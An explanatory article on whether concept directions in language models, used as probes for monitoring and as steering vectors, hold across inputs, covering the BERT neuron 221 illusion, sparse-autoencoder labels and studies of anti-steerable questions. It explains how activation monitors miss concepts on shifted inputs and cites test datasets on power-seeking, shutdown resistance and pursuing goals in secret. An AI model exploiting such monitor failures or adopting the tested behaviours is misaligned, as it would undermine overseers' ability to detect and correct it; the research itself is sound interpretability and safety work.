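# Concept directions that hold only in part of a language model's activation space, and what this means for steering vectors and probes

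## What it means for a concept direction to hold only locally

A concept direction is a vector in a neural network's internal space along which a human concept, such as truth, harm or deception, increases. Researchers extract these vectors from large language models to monitor and steer the models. A monitor measures how far the model's internal state lies along the direction and flags it when the value passes a limit. Steering adds the vector to the internal state while the model runs, which can make the output more truthful or less toxic, for example.

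Both uses assume that a direction will keep its meaning on untested inputs. Developers fit the direction on a limited set of examples, called the calibration data, and then apply it to whatever users type. A global direction keeps its meaning throughout the activation space, while a local direction keeps its meaning only within one region. A region is a part of the space that similar inputs occupy, such as inputs from one task, one type of text or one stage of a conversation. Work on the language model BERT in 2021 added an intermediate category for concepts that hold across one dataset. Outside its region, a local direction can cause a monitor to miss the concept and a steering vector to shift the model's behavior in the wrong direction.

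### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Just as two numbers specify a point on a plane, an activation specifies a point in a space with many dimensions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives a range from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

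Most probes and steering vectors work on the residual stream of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The stream starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads from it through a linear map and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of that encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special status, and anyone looking for meaning there has to look for directions.

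A linear probe, the simplest tool for reading an activation x, computes the score w·x + b. The vector w holds one weight for each entry of x, and w·x is the sum of the entries after each is multiplied by its weight. The probe classifies the concept as present when the score exceeds zero, so the bias b sets the threshold. Researchers usually fit w and b by logistic regression on labelled activations. They often evaluate the probe by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1 and random guessing has 0.5. AUROC does not depend on the threshold.

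For steering, the commonest recipe is the difference of means. In the version that Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, adopted, the model receives a question followed by one of two answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. Subtracting the second activation from the first and averaging over the dataset gives the vector:

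v = average of [a(question, positive answer) − a(question, negative answer)]

Steering replaces x with x + αv as the model runs, where α sets the strength and a negative α suppresses the behaviour. Tan and colleagues varied α from −1.5 to 1.5 and added the vector at the last token of a single middle layer. Because αv does not depend on x, steering at a given α adds the same vector for every input.

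Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *Representation Engineering*. The term means reading and changing a model through directions like these, without trying to trace individual neurons. They extracted a direction by taking pairs of contrasting prompts, as few as five in all, and keeping the main axis along which the activations in each pair differed. They recognized early on the weakness of adding the same vector to every input. As a stronger alternative, they ran each input through the model under two opposed prompts and used the difference in activations to steer that input alone.

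### Why a single direction seemed plausible

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, brought the phrase into wide use in machine learning. They called the properties of an input that a network represents its features, and called a representation linear if the activation is a weighted sum of fixed feature directions:

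x = s₁W₁ + s₂W₂ + s₃W₃ + …

Each W is the direction of one feature, and each s is how strongly that feature is present. A well-known earlier example of this idea comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

Elhage and colleagues gave three reasons why networks might represent features linearly. A neuron that matches its input against a template naturally produces a linear output. The next layer can pick out a linearly encoded feature in one step, but not a nonlinearly encoded one. And a feature with its own direction lets the network generalize to inputs unlike those it was trained on, which makes learning more efficient. They also described a benefit for researchers, which they called decomposability. If the meaning of each feature does not depend on the values of the others, a person can understand a network one feature at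 a time.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted two new papers using that phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. A substantial share of them invoked the hypothesis to justify linear tools rather than to test it.

Zou and colleagues extracted truth directions for three Llama 2 chat models from three unrelated sets of examples, some with only about ten items. They used these directions to choose answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The directions from the three sets gave average accuracies of 57%, 61% and 61%, compared with 32% when answers were scored by the model's own probabilities. They concluded that the models had a consistent internal concept of truth. A direction that meant nothing beyond the examples it came from would be unlikely to do so well.

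If the hypothesis is read literally, its equation also implies that a concept's direction is the same in every region of the activation space. Suppose W₁ represents truth and the other terms represent topic, style and length. Changing a statement from false to true then moves the activation along W₁, whatever the other terms are. Changing the topic may move the whole cloud of activations to a distant part of the space, but it cannot rotate the truth direction.

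Proponents of the linear representation hypothesis have since become less committed to the claim that each feature is one-dimensional. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separated this claim from the claim that features add and scale linearly, which he held more firmly. Some features need more than one dimension. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

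### Fitting the data and holding everywhere

"The model has a truth direction" can mean two things. The weak claim is that for a given set of inputs there exists some w and b that separate the true statements from the false. The strong claim is that there exists one w that does so for every set of inputs. Only the order of the quantifiers differs, but a high score on held-out examples from the same dataset supports the weak claim alone. (The literature also uses "weak" and "strong" for another distinction, whether some features or all features are linear.)

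Lee and colleagues argue that only the weak form is well defined. In their formulation, a claim of linearity has to specify the model, the layer, the feature and the distribution of inputs. The claim holds if some linear map predicts the feature on that distribution with an average error below a stated tolerance. They cite GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, which solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one. Their advice is good for stating results, but it does not make the strong claim meaningless. A developer who ships a probe relies on the strong claim, or at least on a version of it broad enough to cover the users' inputs.

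A concept direction can seem local because the concept was misidentified. Nanda and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues recount, studied a small transformer trained on the move sequences of Othello games. Linear probes trained to classify discs as black or white reached accuracies of only 62% to 75%. Probes trained to classify them as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player to move, reached 99%. The player to move alternates, so a direction for "mine" points to black on one turn and to white on the next. Someone searching for "black" would have found a direction that reverses with every move, and might have concluded that it holds only locally, although the slightly different concept "mine" has a global direction.

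### Reading a concept and changing behaviour

A probe that reads a concept accurately shows that the activation contains the information, but not that the model uses it to produce its output. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. Only an intervention, such as steering, can test for use. Zou and colleagues also caution that reading establishes a correlation, and that a vector that reads a concept well may be bad at controlling it.

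A steering vector and a probe are also different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows this by changing the coordinates used to describe the activation space. For example, if activations have two entries, (p, q), and a concept is represented entirely by p, the steering vector is (1, 0) because adding it raises p. The probe is also (1, 0) because it reads off p. The same activations can be written as (p + q, q) without changing the model. Raising p by one still adds (1, 0), but recovering p now requires subtracting the second entry from the first, so the probe becomes (1, −1), at 45 degrees to the steering vector.

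This matters for evidence about rotation, because researchers often compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Two probes fitted on different datasets can have a low cosine because the background variation differs, even when the displacement from false to true is the same in both datasets.

The FAR.AI talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* shows that three notions of linearity (word-vector differences, probes and steering vectors) coincide under a suitably chosen measure of angle, although they have no obvious reason to agree. Lee and colleagues object that the underlying proofs cover only a model's final layer, whereas probes and steering vectors tend to work best in the middle layers.

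### A vector that steers one region backwards

Picture a model whose activations have just two entries, and which encodes truth in two ways. In region A, perhaps short factual questions, going from a false statement to a true one moves the activation by (1, 0). In region B, perhaps long role-play conversations, the same change moves it by (−0.5, 0.866), a step of equal length pointing 120 degrees away. A developer gathers calibration data, 90% from A and 10% from B, with true and false statements in equal numbers in each, and takes the difference of means. The result is the weighted average of the two regional directions:

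v = 0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (−0.5, 0.866) ≈ (0.85, 0.087)

The cosine between v and A's direction is 0.99, but between v and B's direction it is −0.41. Adding v to a false statement in A moves it 85% of the way to true. In B, adding v moves a false statement away from true by 35% of the distance between false and true. B's inputs are therefore anti-steerable, meaning that the vector produces the reverse of the intended change. v also fails as a probe in B, because it scores true statements below false ones.

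The mean effect over the calibration data hides this variation. It is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.73 of a full step in the right direction. In this set-up the mean effect always equals the squared length of v, so it can never be negative. A difference-of-means vector therefore looks helpful on average over the data that produced it, however many of those inputs it pushes backwards.

More data from B would partly help. Once A's share falls below two thirds, the vector no longer steers B the wrong way. With equal shares, v is (0.25, 0.433), which has a cosine of 0.5 with both regional directions but moves activations only a quarter of the proper distance along each. Quadrupling α would correct this, but it would also move every activation sideways by 1.7 times the proper distance, into parts of the space where the model may never have operated. In this example, no single vector works properly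 in both regions, so no mixture of data can produce one.

### The right direction with the wrong threshold

A monitor can fail just as badly when the concept direction is the same across regions. Suppose a probe reads a single coordinate and labels an item true if the value exceeds 1. In region A, false items lie at 0 and true items at 2, so the probe makes no mistakes. In region B, false items lie at 3 and true items at 5, so the probe labels every item true.

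Within B, the probe ranks every true item above every false one, giving an AUROC of 1. But all the items in B lie above its threshold, so it labels them all true and is wrong about half. Its bias, fitted in A, is −1, while classifying B correctly takes a bias of −4. This difference would not affect a steering vector, because the step from false to true is 2 in both regions. Yao and colleagues state the general rule that shifting all activations by the same amount leaves a difference vector unchanged but means a probe needs a new bias.

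Pooling the two regions, with equal numbers of items from each group, lowers the AUROC to 0.75 because the false items at 3 outrank the true items at 2. The same probe can therefore look flawless, mediocre or useless on the same items, depending on whether an evaluator ranks within B, ranks across both regions or counts errors at the fixed threshold.

The linear representation hypothesis permits shifts of this kind. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that a given range of probe values represents the same truth value in every context.

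### Four explanations for a direction that fails

A direction may work on its calibration data but fail on other inputs for one or more of the following reasons.

The direction may rotate between regions, as in the two-region example. The model then encodes the concept differently in different contexts, and a single vector can only be a compromise between the directions. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect this. The method fits one shared direction for all contexts and, for each context, a correction at right angles to it. It then gives each example the correction that belongs to another context. If accuracy falls, the corrections carried part of the concept. In a check on activations with a known, planted structure, swapping the corrections barely reduced accuracy when the concept had one common direction, but reduced it greatly when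 the two contexts had conflicting ones.

The offset may change between regions while the direction stays the same, as in the threshold example. This failure is the easiest to repair, because a modest number of examples from the new region is enough to set a new threshold, whereas a rotated direction would have to be refitted in thousands of dimensions. The sign of this failure is that the probe still ranks examples within the new region well, but its accuracy at the old threshold drops sharply.

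A third possibility is that the direction never represented the concept, but tracked something correlated with it in the calibration data, and the correlation doesn't hold in the new inputs. Karlekar and colleagues constructed such a case with grammatical number. In their training data, 95% of singular subjects appeared in simple phrases and 95% of plural subjects came with a relative clause ("that the father visits"). A difference-of-means probe scored 93.3% on test data with the same pattern, 50.0% when the pattern was absent and 6.0% when it was reversed. A probe based only on sentence structure would score 95%, 50% and 5%, so the direction tracked almost nothing but sentence structure.

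Better fitting recovered much of the lost performance. On the reversed data, the shared direction of Karlekar and colleagues scored 84.5% in a middle-to-late layer of GPT-2, a small older model, but it scored only 44.5% on harmful requests in one layer of the larger Qwen2.5-7B. The difference-of-means vector detected grammatical number poorly, yet it was the only one of the nine methods compared that shifted GPT-2 towards the opposite verb form at that layer on the reversed data, so a failed probe does not prove that steering along the same vector will fail.

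The correlate is harder to identify for real concepts. Lampinen and colleagues found that a "factuality" direction reversed when they told a model that it was opposite day. They suspected that the direction had tracked whichever answer the model treated as appropriate, which in ordinary use is the factual one.

Finally, the concept may have a global direction that the researchers estimated or applied badly. Tan and colleagues list small or poor datasets among the possible reasons that steering fails. Sampling error alone can make a direction appear to rotate. Suppose the true difference vector has length 1 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and each example pair adds independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every coordinate. Two vectors estimated from separate samples of 40 pairs will have a cosine of about 0.5, so the direction will appear to have turned by about 60 degrees even though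 both vectors estimate the same one.

There is as much room for error in how a vector is applied. Tan and colleagues added their vector at one layer and one token. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) added one at every layer and every token. A vector that fails with one method may work with the other.

A comparison by Beaglehole and colleagues also shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart from scores alone. They fitted detectors for hallucinations (invented content) in question answering, using the model Llama 3.1 8B, and then applied the same directions to hallucinations in general. On the original task, logistic regression was 92.8% accurate, slightly better than their own nonlinear method at 91.6%. After the transfer, logistic regression had an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.24, compared with 0.67 for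 the nonlinear method. Bad estimation would explain the gap. But the figures also imply that the logistic probe missed at least three quarters of the hallucinations, which could also happen if the threshold was too high for the new text.

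## BERT's neuron 221: one direction, a different meaning in each text collection

Most work on probes and steering vectors starts with a concept and looks for a direction that represents it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) started with directions already in the model and asked people what each one seemed to represent. Their answers depended on which texts they had read. The paper was the first to state this problem clearly. It is now dated, since BERT is a small model that Google released in 2018, which fills in missing words and cannot hold a conversation, but researchers still label directions in much the same way.

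### What the annotators saw

In this study, a neuron is one entry of an activation, and BERT-base has 768 neurons at each layer. Neuron 221's value therefore measures how far an activation lies along the direction whose only non-zero entry belongs to that neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences through BERT-base and kept the final layer's activation for each. The sentences came from four collections: questions posted on Quora, a question-answering benchmark built on Wikipedia, Wikipedia itself, and books. They took the ten highest-scoring sentences for each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions. Two annotators from a pool of six then looked for a pattern in each set of ten. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023) explains that a pattern was a single property the sentences shared, such as their length or similar vocabulary.

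Neuron 221 was the study's main example. The Quora questions that activated it most shared an obvious theme, as did the Wikipedia passages and the sentences from novels, but the theme was different in each collection. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have confidently given the neuron a label that was wrong for the other two.

Other neurons also showed more than one pattern. The annotators found patterns in 80% of the sets from neurons, and about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, compared with the one expected if each neuron had a single stable meaning.

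People often see patterns in noise, so the annotators also received sets of ten sentences picked at random. They reported a pattern in 14% of these sets. That rate is high enough to cast doubt on any single label, but it is far below 80%, so most of the patterns were real. However, a pattern found in one collection does not necessarily describe the neuron in others.

In the more surprising control, the sets for random directions had patterns 82% of the time, about as often as the sets for neurons. Nothing in BERT's training singles out a randomly drawn direction, so if one looks as meaningful as a neuron, looking meaningful is weak evidence that the model uses a direction for anything.

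### Why the extremes of any direction look alike

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to two facts, one about text collections and one about BERT's activation space.

Each collection covers a narrow range of English, and BERT's activations for different collections lie in different regions. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its activations. Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, had already found something similar without using any labels. They took 10,000 sentences from film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, the Koran and software manuals, averaged BERT-base's final-layer activations over each sentence, and used an algorithm to group the averages into five clusters. They named each cluster after its most common source, and 87.7% of the sentences came from the source their cluster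 was named after. With simple word vectors, the figure was 53.7%.

The regions reflect a sentence's content more than the collection it came from. For example, one of the legal sentences grouped with the medical ones was about viruses. A collection is therefore a convenient proxy for a region, though some of its sentences fall in other regions.

Now write a sentence's activation as x = c + d, where c is the average of its collection and d is the sentence's own departure from that average. Its score along a direction w is

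w·x = w·c + w·d

Within one collection, w·c is the same for every sentence, so w·d alone determines which ten sentences rank highest. Suppose that medical questions happen to have the largest w·d among Quora questions, and that descriptions of weather do among sentences from novels. The direction will then seem to mean "medicine" to someone reading the Quora questions and "weather" to someone reading the novels, even if nothing in BERT connects the two topics.

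Pooling the collections does not solve this. In a pooled ranking, w·c varies between collections, so the top ten may all come from the collection whose average is furthest along w. The annotator then sees one coherent theme and no sign of the others.

This does not explain why the sentences at the edge resemble each other at all. In a round, featureless cloud, they would not. If 156,000 points, about the average size of the four collections, were scattered evenly around a centre in 768 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, the ten points furthest along any one direction would lie roughly four standard deviations out. But they could still differ in the other 767 dimensions. The typical distance between two of them would be 39.2, the same to one decimal place as between two points chosen at random from the whole cloud.

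Sentences whose BERT activations lie close together tend to resemble each other, a property that Bolukbasi and colleagues call local semantic coherence. The sentences at the edge of a collection's activations also tend to be neighbours, so almost any direction has a group of similar sentences at its far end. This explains the result with random directions. It also explains why the theme changes between collections, since each collection has a different group of sentences at the edge.

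### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues placed dataset-level concepts between global and local ones. A dataset-level concept is consistent along a direction throughout one text collection, but the same direction may represent a different concept or none in another collection. A local concept, in their narrow sense, exists only in a small neighbourhood of similar sentences, such as the group at the edge. Moving along the direction elsewhere in the same collection does not strengthen the concept.

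A monitor that uses a probe along the "medicine" direction will rank ordinary Quora questions by how medical they are if medicine is a dataset-level concept there. If the concept is only local, the probe will pick out a handful of extreme questions and rank the rest arbitrarily. The top ten sentences aren't enough to tell which is the case, because they make up less than one in 15,000 of a collection of 156,000.

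To look beyond extreme activations, Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether individual tokens became steadily more common, or steadily rarer, from sentences with low activation of a neuron to those with high activation. They called a neuron and a token with such a trend a monotonic pair. A pair that is monotonic in one collection is evidence for a dataset-level concept. Evidence for a global concept requires the same trend in several collections, and the share of monotonic pairs fell when the trend had to hold in more collections.

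An extra requirement can only remove pairs, so some fall was bound to happen, and it is more useful to compare the results with chance. If the sentences were cut into five groups by activation, a token's frequency would steadily rise or fall across the groups by chance once in 60 times, because 2 of the 120 possible orders are steady. This would happen in both of two given collections once in 3,600 times, and in half of those cases the token would become more common in one collection and less common in the other. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted rising and falling pairs separately, so their figures can be used to distinguish trends that carry over from trends that reverse, which are worse for steering than no trend at all.

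A pair that shows the same trend in all four collections is the best candidate for a global direction that this test can produce. But a token's frequency is a crude proxy for a concept. "Not" can become more common along a direction that doesn't represent negation, and a concept could have a global direction but fail the test because different collections express it in different words.

### How much the BERT result can support

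The annotators looked at 25 neurons, about 3% of those in one layer of one model with some 110 million parameters. That sample is large enough to show that the illusion is common in this layer, but too small to determine whether neurons and random directions differ by a few percentage points. It also included no neurons from the middle layers, where researchers now place most probes and steering vectors.

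The study's choice of activation is also questionable. It represented each sentence by the activation at a marker that BERT puts at the start of its input. *Sentence-BERT (2019)* reports that distances between these activations match human judgements of sentence similarity poorly, and less well than distances between averaged GloVe vectors, a much simpler method. Yet classifiers trained on the same activations averaged 84.7% over seven tasks, against 81.5% for GloVe. The illusion would probably still arise despite the poor distances, because it requires only that neighbouring sentences share something noticeable, such as length or form.

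Unfamiliar text is not a good explanation either, because neuron 221's apparent meaning differed between Wikipedia and books, and Google trained BERT on both.

Nobody had fitted these directions to data, which is the study's most important limit for probes and steering vectors. A neuron can mean different things in different collections even if the same space contains a global truth direction that isn't aligned with any neuron. The study undermines labels that come from reading top examples, but it doesn't show that a direction fitted to labelled examples of truth or harm will fail on new text. Testing that takes a different kind of experiment.

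### Simplified models that stop matching the original

Like a verbal label, a simplified model used to describe the original model can fail on new inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the attention mechanism, which determines which earlier tokens the model uses, by keeping only the few directions along which its internal vectors varied most across 1,000 training strings.

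Four dimensions were enough for the simplified model to make nearly the same predictions as the original on strings with familiar structures. Its predictions differed considerably on unfamiliar structures, where the original remained almost perfect. The discarded dimensions had looked like noise because they were rarely needed for the training strings. The remaining dimensions held coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth.

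Friedman and colleagues saw the same gap in models trained to complete Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. It was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. In those cases, simplifying a single attention head cut agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the new languages. More deeply nested Java produced no visible gap. The researchers suggest that fitting the simplification on more varied data would close some of the gap, but the simplification can drop a feature that varies little even when the data include it.

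These were also small models, and the failure is not universal. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers on synthetic tasks where several rules fit the training data equally well. They predicted which rule each model would follow on unfamiliar inputs using only its attention patterns on familiar ones. But when they disabled the patterns that had predicted the rules, they found that some had been suppressing the rule they predicted.

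### The illusion in sparse autoencoders

The closest modern counterpart to labelling neurons is labelling the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers usually have one language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it, and a second model score how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other texts.

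High interpretability scores are almost as easy to get from sparse autoencoders as patterns were from random directions in BERT. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose key parts were held at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) randomized the language model instead and often found similar scores for trained and random models, although the gap was wider for the smallest models. The random models' features tended to respond to just one or a few tokens, so the descriptions could be accurate without showing anything the model had learned.

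The choice of text collection also matters, but comparing collections can overstate its effect. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same features on different collections. Between two general web collections, the ten most interpretable features by one measure overlapped only 0.68 times as much as expected by chance. However, on three of the paper's four measures, the top ten changed about as much with a fresh sample from the same collection. To show that a feature changes its meaning between regions, one must therefore know how much its apparent meaning changes within a region. Methods that divide activation space into thousands of regions need the same check, and so do claims of change over time, such as the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues report within a single conversation.

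*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the case the BERT study left open, because it starts with a concept, whether a question can be answered. In Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, linear probes on the residual stream, which are directions fitted to labelled examples, beat autoencoder features on the kind of data the probes were fitted to. On other answerability datasets, the features transferred inconsistently, and the probes' results also varied widely.

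## Steering vectors that push many inputs the wrong way

The BERT study left open whether the effect of a direction fitted to labelled examples of a concept can also vary between inputs. Tan and colleagues gave the first detailed answer for steering in 2024. Earlier studies had mostly reported a steering vector's average effect over a test set, but Tan and colleagues measured the effect on each question separately. They found that many vectors pushed the model the wrong way on a large share of questions, even though the questions came from the same datasets as the calibration data.

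### Measuring the effect on each question

The study used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. A language model had written most of them to test the attitudes and habits of other models. They cover political and religious views, personality traits, and risks such as power-seeking and resistance to shutdown. A typical question is whether the model would say it can reach its goals better by working in secret, with "Yes" and "No" as options A and B.

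Tan and colleagues fitted vectors on 40% of each dataset, used 10% to choose settings and tested on the remaining half. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat at layer 13 and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat at layer 21. When they repeated the search for the best layer on the datasets where steering had worked worst, they got the same layer for almost all of them, so a badly chosen layer does not explain the failures.

Before a language model picks a token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit. The study's basic measure is the logit of the positive answer minus the logit of the negative one, written m here. When m is 0, the two answers are equally likely, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds of the positive answer by about 2.7. The researchers computed m at seven steering strengths α and fitted a straight line:

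m(α) ≈ m₀ + sα

The slope s is the steerability, and a question with a negative s is anti-steerable. For example, if m is −3 at a strength of −1, −1 without steering and 1 at a strength of 1, the steerability is 2. Adding the vector at a strength of 1 then turns a preference for the negative answer into an equally strong preference for the positive one.

Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and every dataset had some anti-steerable questions, meaning questions with negative steerability. In a dataset about accepting a neutral change of goals, most questions clustered around a high value. A dataset about preferring immediate rewards had two clusters, and in some datasets with two clusters, one lay below zero. In several datasets, nearly half the questions were anti-steerable.

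If about half the questions have a negative slope, the vector may have no real effect, since chance alone would make about half the slopes slightly negative. A separate cluster of slopes well below zero is worse, because it means the vector consistently steers the model the wrong way on those questions.

### When the answer format decides the sign

Tan and colleagues found that the format of the answers often predicted on which questions steering worked badly. They had randomized whether the positive answer was A or B, and whether it was "Yes" or "No", so neither label was more common among the positive answers. Even so, the models were often easier to steer towards the positive answer when it had a particular label. That label was B in the dataset about neutral changes of goals and A in one about the model's knowledge of itself. Steering towards "Yes" was usually easier than steering towards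 "No".

Language models are also known to prefer certain answer positions, whatever the question. This bias changes m₀, and a developer can correct it by adjusting the logits. Tan and colleagues found a bias in the slope s, which that adjustment doesn't affect.

This bias can reverse the effect on half of a balanced dataset. Suppose each unit of steering strength raises m by 0.5 because of the intended behaviour, and also shifts the logits by 1 in favour of "Yes" over "No". Questions whose positive answer is "Yes" then have a steerability of 1.5, and questions whose positive answer is "No" have −0.5. The average is 0.5, so the vector appears to work, but it lowers m on half the questions. Balanced calibration data removes any fixed difference between "Yes" and "No" from the vector, but the model's later layers may still respond to the vector differently for the two answers.

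The format explained much of the variation in steerability in some datasets, but in many others most of the variation had no known cause. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering at all. Tan and colleagues suggested that the data for these behaviours might be poor, that the model might not represent them linearly, or that it might treat one labelled behaviour as several separate ones.

### Steering under a different prompt

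Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors under prompts that differed from the calibration data. They added a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." The sentence went either at the start of the user's message or in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model. They then applied a vector fitted under one prompt while the model was running under another. They rescaled the vectors to a common length so that longer ones would not look more effective.

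Vectors that worked well under their own prompts mostly worked under the new ones. Across datasets, the rank correlation between steerability in the two settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. But on average the vectors had a weaker effect under the new prompts, particularly in Qwen.

The same behaviours also tended to be easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 under the original prompt. Steerability therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour and the questions chosen to represent it than on the model.

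Steering vectors transferred somewhat better between prompts under which the unsteered model gave similar answers. The link was weak, with correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen between the gap in behaviour and the quality of transfer. The gap in behaviour was much more strongly correlated with the cosine between the vectors fitted under the two prompts, which fell as the gap grew (−0.63 for Llama and −0.86 for Qwen). The difference-of-means vector therefore changes direction with the prompt. This is awkward for developers, who mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour that it does not already show.

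These changes were mild because the questions stayed the same and only a sentence of instruction differed. They still went further than the usual evaluation, which uses familiar data and so cannot show that a direction holds elsewhere. The transfer results suggest that, for behaviours that already steer well, a direction often still works on data that differs slightly from the calibration data.

### Seven ways to build the same vector

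If the calibration prompts caused the unreliability, better prompts should produce more reliable vectors. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and 36 of the multiple-choice datasets. They varied whether the prompts included an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. This gives seven usable combinations, because the positive and negative prompts would be identical without any of the three.

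For each dataset and prompt type, the researchers fitted a vector on 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. They counted a question as anti-steerable if adding the vector at a strength of 1 lowered m.

All seven prompt types moved the average in the right direction, and none was clearly the best. Depending on the prompt type, 29% to 43% of the questions moved the wrong way. The share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

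*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that appeared online in February 2026, reports separate results for the most and least steerable datasets. In the six most steerable datasets, between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way, and m rose by an average of 2.12 to 3.15, which multiplies the odds of the intended answer by 8 to 23. In the six least steerable datasets, about half the questions moved the wrong way, and for some prompt types even the average effect was negative. The average can be negative here, unlike in the earlier two-region example, because Braun measured the model's answers to new questions.

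Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions when they came from different prompt types, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. Some difference is expected, because an activation recorded after an answer has been filled in comes from a different step of the model's computation than one recorded just before the model answers.

Nevertheless, the same datasets were easy to steer whichever prompt type the vectors came from. The results for individual questions were much less consistent. Braun found that the effects of vectors from two prompt types on the same questions were sometimes negatively correlated. A question can therefore be anti-steerable with one vector but steer correctly with another vector for the same behaviour.

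### Predicting which behaviours will steer well

Braun and colleagues looked for warning signs in the calibration data and found two. One is directional agreement. Let dᵢ be the activation difference for question i, so that the steering vector v is the average of all the dᵢ. Then

directional agreement = average of cos(dᵢ, v)

It is 1 if all the differences point the same way, and close to 0 if they have almost nothing in common.

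The other is the discriminability index, d′, which measures how well the steering direction separates positive activations from negative ones. The researchers project every activation onto the line along v and compute

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the projected positive and negative activations, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76 and a d′ of 2 to an AUROC of 0.92.

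Braun found that, across the 36 datasets, higher values of either measure had statistically significant correlations with larger average effects and with fewer anti-steerable questions. A developer can compute both measures before steering anything, so they offer an easy way to identify behaviours that are likely to steer badly. However, the correlations compare whole datasets and do not show which inputs a vector will push the wrong way. The tests also used new questions from the same datasets, so it is unclear whether either measure predicts success after a distribution shift.

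The lengths of the vectors can be used to estimate how closely the differences agreed in direction. Because v is the average of the differences, its length equals their average extent along it. If the differences have similar lengths, their directional agreement is roughly the length of v divided by the length of a typical difference. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as v in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones, which implies an agreement of about 0.5 in the first group and below 0.25 in the second. Even for behaviours that steered well, a typical difference pointed about 60 degrees away from the steering vector.

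A vector can steer inputs backwards even when directional agreement is high. In the earlier example where 90% of the calibration data came from region A, agreement would be 0.85, but the vector would steer every input in region B backwards.

### What low agreement can mean

Braun concludes that the model has no single global direction for many behaviours, and that adding the same vector to every input is too simple for them. Low agreement fits that explanation, because a direction that rotates between regions would scatter the individual differences. Noise or a label that covers several behaviours would also scatter them.

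The following table compares three imaginary datasets. In all three, the directional agreement is 0.5 and the average cosine between pairs of differences is 0.25.

| Cause of the scatter | Cosine between two differences | Effect of adding v |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, plus noise that varies from question to question | About 0.25 for every pair | The full intended step for every input |
| One concept with two equally common directions, 120 degrees apart | 1 within a region, −0.5 between regions | A quarter of the intended step in each region |
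| Four equally common behaviours under one label, at right angles to each other | 1 within a behaviour, 0 between behaviours | A quarter of the intended step for each behaviour |

In the dataset with noise, each difference combines the step that represents the behaviour with details of the question, such as its topic. Averaging removes most of those details, so the vector works despite the low agreement. In the dataset with four behaviours, each behaviour could have its own good global direction, in which case the remedy would be to fit four vectors.

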